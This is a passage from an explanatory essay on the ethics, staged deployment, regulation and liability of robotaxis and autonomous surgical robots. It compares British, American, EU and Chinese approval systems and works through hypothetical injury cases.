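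People may also lose trust in the machines. *Robots are the future, and we don't trust them* (Maxwell, 2018) describes a University of Wisconsin experiment in which students forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms. They could get advice from a computer or a human specialist. When both began giving bad advice, the students gave up on the computer much sooner than on the specialist.

In 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular San Francisco shop cat. When a Waymo later appeared in a music video at a concert, the crowd fell almost silent, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has a precarious road ahead*. Koopman had warned in 2023 that a loss of trust could be catastrophic for the company. That has not happened so far, and many passengers still use the service.

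### Who can refuse the risk?

| | Can refuse beforehand | Can withdraw once it has started |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes, if someone mentions the robot | Not under general anaesthetic |
| Robotaxi passenger | Yes | Usually, by making the car pull over |
| Pedestrian or road worker | No | No |

Pedestrians can avoid robotaxis only by staying off the street, and road workers have to stand beside traffic to do their jobs. Kelety reports that when California banned driverless Waymos from its motorways, it cited the workers in construction zones the cars had entered.

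Pedestrians' lack of consent is not enough to rule out robotaxis, because they do not consent to human drivers either. They are better off when a robotaxi replaces a human driver who is more likely to hit them. The consent objection is stronger while nobody knows whether robotaxis are safer, because pedestrians are then part of an experiment they did not agree to join. It is also stronger if robotaxis lower the average risk but raise it for some people. For example, they might injure fewer pedestrians but endanger road workers by entering closed lanes more often than human drivers do.

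Patients have much more say, provided they know what they are agreeing to. In one of Jones and Bramstedt's hypothetical cases, a patient did not know that an AI-assisted robot had operated on her because neither her surgeon nor the consent form had mentioned it. In the real operations studied in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, three of 15 patients were unsure afterwards whether the surgeon had used a robot, although every operation had involved one. More than two-thirds of those surveyed thought that a robot could perform most or all of the surgery.

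Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 recent surgery patients for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026). 56% were quite or extremely willing to have an operation in which a robot did some of the work without the surgeon's control, but only 14% were as willing if the robot would control decisions that could leave them disabled. All the patients expected the surgeon to be in the room. One woman said she would ride in an autonomous car but did not want a fully autonomous robot to operate on her while she was under anaesthetic.

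The sample was small, and most people the researchers contacted did not take part. The interviewers had also described some of the robots' benefits, which may have made people more willing.

### Can a patient agree to an untested robot?

In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) discuss an invented patient, Ms A, whose surgeon recommends a robot that would do parts of her operation automatically. The FDA has approved the robot only for other kinds of surgery. Chappell and Teven say the surgeon must tell her that nobody, including the programmers, knows exactly how the software reaches its decisions. They add that true informed consent "might not be possible" because the procedure is unproven.

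Being unable to fully explain a surgical robot's decisions is a smaller problem than not knowing its risks. One side of the debate in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues that patients have never needed to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. Doctors do not fully understand how general anaesthetics work, but patients can consent to them because doctors know how often they cause harm. The other side replies that doctors show respect for patients by explaining their decisions. This is a good reason for surgeons to explain what they can, but patients can still consent when part of the explanation is missing.

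The lack of testing is more serious, because nobody can tell Ms A how often the robot fails. She therefore cannot consent as people do to routine surgery, where the surgeon can say roughly how often things go wrong. She can still agree to take part in an experiment if the surgeon says plainly that the risk is unknown and describes the alternatives, and if an ethics committee has independently judged the experiment reasonable.

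Finding volunteers may be difficult. The patients Wu and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how often a robot had succeeded and failed, and did not want to be among the first people it operated on.

### Should the choice belong to patients?

In *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, Singer (2026) argues that patients should be free to choose AI-assisted surgery without waiting for a central authority to permit it. Singer is a surgeon at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation. He was responding to a proposal in a *JAMA Surgery* commentary that surgeons take the lead in making the rules.

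Singer argues that patients should weigh the benefits by their own values, because they bear the risks and live with the results. He distrusts all gatekeepers because he thinks both regulators and surgeons tend to slow innovation and protect those already established. He would hold companies and surgeons liable for what each controls instead of requiring permission, and he would forbid companies to misrepresent their robots. He also wants open reporting of results and failures, and independent organisations that rate robots but cannot block them.

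Medical ethicists and surgeons have made several arguments against this. Chappell and Teven's point about unproven procedures is the most important, because Singer's patients would need results to compare and a new robot has none. A proper trial of a robot that joins bowel could need about 2,700 patients, and a company that could sell the robot without a trial would have less reason to pay for one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an American surgeons' society, calls for randomised trials before anyone sells a robot that can start irreversible actions by itself. It argues that there is no time during an operation to check and correct a wrong recommendation.

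Both sides would let a patient refuse the robot, and Chappell and Teven would respect that refusal even if the robot had become better than the older treatment. The two sides disagree about whether patients should be free to accept a robot that has not passed a trial. Singer's case is strongest for someone with no good alternative, such as a patient whose condition surgeons cannot treat. It is weak for an ordinary gallbladder removal, which surgeons already do safely, because the patient would take an unknown risk for little benefit.

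### Releasing the machines in stages

Companies and surgeons can also release a machine gradually and learn how well it works while few people are at risk. For a driverless car, this means starting with narrow operating limits and widening them. Waymo carried passengers on city streets for years before it began motorway rides in November 2025. After the ban a year later, it went back to testing on motorways with trained staff behind the wheel. In London it was still using safety drivers when it missed its target of a full service by September 2026, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*.

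Surgeons have a more formal system called IDEAL, which stands for Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term monitoring. It exists because the trials used for drugs do not suit new operations very well. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains that the result of an operation depends on the surgeon's skill, and that surgeons keep refining a new technique as they learn. Guzman and colleagues describe how a robot that uses AI should pass through these stages.

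| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 (before patients) | Engineers test the AI separately, then test the robot in simulators |
| 1 and 2a (idea and development) | Surgeons use it on the first few patients and refine the technique |
| 2b (exploration) | Several hospitals follow more patients and agree on what a trial should measure |
| 3 (assessment) | Researchers compare it with existing treatment in a randomised trial |
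| 4 (long-term monitoring) | Hospitals track its results in wide use |

The robots that have clipped a gallbladder's duct or removed a rabbit's appendix have not reached the first stage of testing in humans. When one does, the early stages will reveal only common problems. If a robot operates on ten patients without seriously injuring anyone, its true rate of serious injury could still be as high as 26%. After 100 such operations, it could still be 3%, which is ten times the usual estimate for bile duct injuries in gallbladder removal.

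Hospitals sometimes adopt a surgical robot before its evaluation is complete, and competition between manufacturers can lead them to do so. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms*, a 2023 review, found that only Intuitive's robots had been through every stage of evaluation. The robots it covered were teleoperated, so a surgeon could compensate for some of their faults.

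Engineers may train an AI system on millions of past cases without ever testing it in a live operation, so *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL for AI, warns against judging a system's maturity by its number of cases. It recommends repeating and widening the tests at every stage.

### Does a staged release meet Dietterich's conditions?

Dietterich wanted engineers to validate the software before a computer took control. In a staged release, the computer may already be in control during the early stages, which are part of the validation. Waymo's motorway service did not meet his condition, because its cars carried passengers before the software could reliably keep them out of construction zones. A company could come closer to meeting it by testing its cars on each new kind of road with a driver on board until such faults stopped appearing.

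Deploying in stages is a better way to handle unknown unknowns. Nobody can list these risks in advance, so it is sensible to encounter them while few people are exposed and the company can still pull back. Staged deployment works only if someone notices the near misses and is willing to stop, as Dietterich's condition on organisations requires, and Waymo's record on that is uneven.

A staged release mostly leaves the condition on cyberattacks untested. A small fleet limits the harm an attacker can do, but that limit disappears as the fleet grows. A company could pass through every stage without facing a large-scale attack, and would then have thousands of cars on the road with no evidence that they could withstand one.

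Surgical robots pose a further problem because a surgeon would stand by in every early stage, so none of those stages would test full autonomy. If a hospital then took the surgeon away, the first time a patient bled unexpectedly, the robot would have to handle it without help, which it had never had to do.

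## Who permits deployment and who answers for harm

Even a careful staged release will injure some people, and they or their families will want someone to answer for it. If nobody was controlling the machine, it may be unfair to blame anybody. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*.

### Can nobody be to blame?

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are fairly responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to act on them.
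2. Nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning while it works, because its manufacturer and its operator cannot predict what it will do.
3. So nobody is fairly responsible when such a machine does harm.

The operator of an ordinary machine can find out from the manual what it will do, and is responsible for using it. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that learn, and gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. The lift was not faulty either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

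Dietterich also worried about control, and concluded that people should never build fully autonomous systems. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, because jobs such as traffic control are too complicated for simpler programs. Having an expert check every decision would not work either, because people often use these machines where no expert is available or fast enough.

The second premise fits today's robotaxis poorly. Engineers train Waymo's software, test it and send the same release to many cars, which do not learn new behaviour while driving. The engineers cannot predict every decision, but they can measure how often the software makes errors and choose whether to release it. Matthias objects that a statistic cannot rule out a particular error. But a company that knowingly exposes the public to a risk can be responsible for doing so, even if it cannot tell who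 will be hurt. Matthias partly accepts this, allowing that the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings.

The law can also make someone pay without proof that they were in control. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A manufacturer that designs a product to learn remains liable if the product learns to do something harmful, so the directive would cover a learning lift that injured someone.

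Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. This deals with compensation better than with blame. A bereaved family may want more than money, though people accept that some deaths have no culprit, such as when a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack. A company being able to avoid blame by not looking for faults is more worrying. Lawmakers can prevent that by requiring companies to look for faults and punishing those that hide what they find.

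### Britain asks for permission first

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a car needs government authorisation before anyone uses it as a self-driving car. It must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching it, ready to step in. The government judges this for particular places and circumstances, so an authorisation includes operating limits.

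The Act requires each authorised car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the car drives. The company must have a good reputation and enough money, and must ensure that the car continues to pass the test. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act also covers Dietterich's concern about handover. A car that asks a person to take over must give them enough time, keep driving safely meanwhile and cope if they do not respond.

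The government can suspend an authorisation while it investigates a suspected breach. A single traffic offence is enough, so driving into a closed motorway lane could lead to a suspension.

The Act holds automated cars to the safety standard of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply this standard, proposes judging cars by their behaviour, such as whether they anticipate hazards, instead of setting a maximum crash rate. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 39% of respondents opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay cars that could save lives.

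It also assumes that if each car behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. But a car could pass every behavioural test and still make a rare mistake that no careful person would make, or share a fault with thousands of others. Under the draft principles, a car should keep control during unexpected events and recognise its own limits, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). This begins to address risks that nobody has foreseen.

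Most of this system is not yet in place. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would vote on the principles in 2027, and the government expects to bring the rest of the Act into force late that year. Until then, companies can apply to run driverless pilots.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires companies to have a safety case, a safety management system, insurance, and protection against cyberattacks on both the car and the company. Remote staff may only advise the car. A company must report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. Passenger services in London also need Transport for London's consent, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

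No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by early September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there that month under ordinary minicab rules, with a licensed driver who remains legally responsible.

### America lets companies sell first

American carmakers certify their own cars. NHTSA sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but it does not approve a car before sale and has no standard for how well software drives. If it later finds a safety defect, it can order a recall.

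A company needs an exemption mainly if its car lacks equipment that the standards require, such as a brake pedal. Amazon's Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Fewer companies may soon need an exemption. Popa's *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a June proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in cars that only drive themselves. In October, NHTSA proposed dropping requirements for some manual lighting controls, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

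These proposals would remove obstacles to deployment without requiring a check of how the cars drive. The government is also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would require manufacturers to write a safety case. They would have to show it to the Department of Transportation only "upon request", according to The Trucker. The Trucker also quotes the head of a truck drivers' association, who objects to "unverified assertions" by companies. States could not ban the sale of a driverless car whose manufacturer had such a safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It is less clear whether this would prevent an order like California's motorway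 ban, which limits where cars may drive rather than their sale.

The bill to set national rules for self-driving cars advanced by only 12 votes to 11 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. The committee had still not reached a consensus when Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reported that another House committee had approved national rules for driverless trucks by 62 votes to 2. Under the truck bill, the manufacturer would take on the driver's duties, but courts would still decide who is liable after a crash, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*.

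California requires separate DMV permits for testing autonomous cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them for public use. A second agency decides whether they may carry paying passengers. To get the deployment permit, a manufacturer must certify that it has tested the cars, that it is satisfied they are safe, and that they meet industry practice on cyberattacks. The manufacturer is therefore the first to judge whether its cars are safe, although the DMV can refuse a permit or suspend it, as it did with Cruise.

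### Approval in the EU and China

The EU has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. A national authority examines the manufacturer's safety case and safety management, runs its own tests, and checks the protection against cyberattacks. The rules include a non-binding target of one death per ten million hours of operation. If human drivers cause one death per million hours, as Mobileye's researchers estimated, cars that met the target would be ten times as safe. As adopted, the rules allowed approval of only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and each country still decides where the cars may run.

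In China, national ministries choose which models can join a pilot programme. The carmaker applies together with the company that will operate the cars. The ministries approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025. Robotaxi companies get their permits from cities, which typically allow tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, then paid rides.

The table shows how far each system checks three of Dietterich's conditions before launch.

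| | Who decides | Validated software | Cyberattack | Reliable organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (pilots) | Government | Safety case and, if needed, a demonstration | Car and operator | Safety management and operating procedures |
| US federal rules | Manufacturer | No check | No check | No check |
| California | Manufacturer, then the state | Manufacturer's certificate and test results | Manufacturer's certificate | Remote communication and emergency plans |
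| EU | National authority | Safety case and tests | Car and manufacturer | Safety management |
| China | Ministries and cities | Tests in stages | Car and company | Operator's safety procedures |

None of these regulatory systems requires proof that a whole fleet could survive a large-scale attack. Britain's pilot scheme and the EU's rules come closest to Dietterich's conditions, but neither has yet been used to supervise a fleet like Waymo's. Advance approval might not have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, because a software release introduced it years after the service began. Regulators must therefore check approved cars again after every important update.

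The American approach has produced far more evidence about safety, but it exposes the public to faults that an examiner might have found first.

### A robotaxi hits a pedestrian

Suppose a robotaxi fails to recognise a woman stepping out from behind a van, brakes too late and breaks her leg.

In Britain, a person injured by a self-driving car would be paid by the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. They would need to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. If they were partly to blame, they would receive less. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Companies in Britain's self-driving pilot scheme already need this insurance.

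No passenger could face prosecution for the car's driving. Nor could a person in the driver's seat while an authorised system is driving, under the 2024 Act, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The government could instead penalise the company, suspend the car's authorisation or order the company to put things right for the victim. Prosecutors could charge the company or its managers if they had falsified safety information or hidden it from the regulator. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt.

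The 2018 Act does not define what it means for a car to "cause" an accident, which matters if the woman ran out too late for any driver to stop. Insurers also need data from the car to determine whether the software was driving, and the government has not yet decided how they will get it, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

In California, the woman would have to file a claim against the robotaxi company and could sue if it refused to pay. She could argue that the company was negligent or that the software's design was defective. She wouldn't have to show who was careless to make the second argument, but her lawyers might need expensive experts to explain why a neural network failed to detect her. Most such cases probably end in a private settlement, so courts have had few chances to develop clear rules.

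The largest unsettled question is whether to compare the software with a reasonable human driver or with the best software available. Under the first standard, the company is not liable if a careful person would also have hit the victim. Under the second, a car that drives better than any human could still be defective because a competitor's car would have stopped. This standard gives companies more reason to improve, but it could also make a fleet that saves lives very expensive to insure.

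Prosecution is less likely. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the car's supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for systems they only partly control. A robotaxi has no such person on board, so American prosecutors would need evidence of a crime by the company or its staff. The charge Cruise admitted concerned its false report, not the collision.

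When a driverless car broke a traffic law, police had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice, which the company must pass on to the DMV.

### How a surgical robot gets approved

Surgical robots need permission before sale in both the United States and the EU. The FDA has three main routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show |
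|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The robot is as safe and effective as that device |
| De Novo classification | The device is a new type with low or moderate risk | Its benefits outweigh its risks, given suitable controls |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | It is safe and effective, usually with evidence from clinical trials |

The FDA cleared the da Vinci, like most surgical robots, because it was similar enough to a device already on the market. A robot that removed gallbladders by itself would be too different from a da Vinci to qualify this way and would probably need full approval. But a manufacturer might avoid full approval by adding autonomy in small steps and comparing each new robot with a slightly less autonomous one. The FDA can refuse the comparison if a new feature raises different safety questions, but it has to notice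 when small changes have added up to a large one.

Dietterich asked in 2014 how anyone could certify a system that keeps changing. Congress provided a partial answer in 2022. A surgical robot manufacturer can now send the FDA a plan listing the software changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes, such as adding a new type of operation, still need one. The rule for robotaxis is much looser, because a company can change how its whole fleet drives without asking NHTSA.

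The FDA has less power over what happens in the operating room, because American law bars it from interfering with the practice of medicine. Surgeons may use a robot for operations that the agency has never reviewed. In 2019 the FDA warned that it had not authorised any surgical robot for preventing or treating cancer, including for mastectomy, but it could not stop surgeons from using robots for these operations. Hospitals decide how much training a surgeon needs. The FDA can therefore check a robot's software and its protection against cyberattacks, but not whether each hospital is a reliable organisation.

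In the EU, an inspection body approved by a national government reviews the robot's design and clinical evidence. The EU's AI Act will add requirements for robots that use AI, including accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The person overseeing the robot will have to be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. Designers can often meet this requirement for robots that mill bone, but it is much harder to meet for robots that operate on soft tissue.

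These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. In December, the Commission proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct requirements and leaving device law to cover them.

According to Singer, the *JAMA Surgery* commentary criticizes both the FDA and the AI Act for not clearly defining human oversight for an operation in which people must decide within seconds.

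### A robot cuts a bile duct

Suppose a robot in an American hospital is removing a gallbladder while a surgeon supervises. It mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it before the surgeon can press stop. The patient needs a second, much larger operation.

A patient harmed by a surgical robot could sue the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer. To win against the surgeon, she would have to show that the surgeon's care fell below the accepted standard, perhaps by choosing an unsuitable patient or looking away. That would be difficult if the surgeon was attentive and no human could have reacted in time. The hospital might be liable for the surgeon's mistakes or for providing poor training. The manufacturer might be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of a known danger. In a 2017 case about a da Vinci surgical robot, Washington State's highest court ruled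 that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

How the FDA authorizes a surgical robot affects an injured patient's chances of compensation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, protects a manufacturer from most claims that it should have designed the device differently. Manufacturers generally lack this protection for robots that the FDA clears by comparison with an older device. If a robot with premarket approval injures a patient and neither the surgeon nor the hospital was careless, the patient might therefore have nobody to claim from. The gap Matthias described would then cover compensation as well as blame.

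No court has settled how to divide responsibility for harm when a surgeon supervises an autonomous robot. A Florida case about Tesla's Autopilot gives some idea of what a jury might do. In 2019 a driver who was reaching for his phone hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. In August 2025 the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the harm at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

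Singer expects courts to blame surgeons by default if there are no clear rules. His principle that liability should follow control is fair, but companies could exploit it. If a robot required the surgeon's approval for every cut, the manufacturer could argue that the surgeon was in control, even if the surgeon had only a second to review each one. Courts would have to ask whether the surgeon had enough time and information to make a real decision.

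If a robot sold under the EU's new product rules injured a patient, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the technology made one too difficult to prove. But in most EU countries the manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might cover a risk nobody knew to look for, leaving the patient to bear the cost. Judges have yet to decide how it applies to software that learns.

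Criminal charges are unlikely in either place unless someone behaved very badly. In England, for example, a surgeon commits gross negligence manslaughter only if the patient dies and the surgeon's conduct was exceptionally bad. Leaving the room while the robot was cutting might qualify, but failing to press the stop button in time would not. A manufacturer that hid a known fault from regulators would be in more danger of prosecution.

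### What surgeons want settled

In June 2026, the American College of Surgeons published a list of such concerns in its *Bulletin*, written by Jacobs, a professor of surgery. The list gives Jacobs's views, not the College's policy. Jacobs thinks patients should know before an operation who or what will perform it and who is accountable if it goes wrong. At present, no surgeon could say with confidence who would be accountable if an operation by a robot working by itself went wrong.

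Distance makes the question harder. Jacobs describes a surgeon in London who used a teleoperated robot to remove the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. If something goes wrong, the patient may not know which country's rules apply or who will step in at the bedside. Even within the United States, a surgeon may need a licence in the patient's state, and if the robot were autonomous, there might be no surgeon to license.

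Money could also influence who uses the robots and how. Jacobs cites a 2026 study that found that surgeons who received larger payments from industry used surgical robots more, though this does not prove that the payments caused it. Robots record every movement and how long an operation takes, but not complications that appear later. A hospital that judged its surgeons by those records might reward speed over safety.

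Jacobs wants surgeons to set standards for AI, as the College and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, did for surgery in general. An accreditor can inspect training, staffing and near-miss reporting, which the FDA cannot do when it reviews a robot. The accreditor could also refuse to let a hospital use an autonomous robot without a team able to finish the operation by hand.
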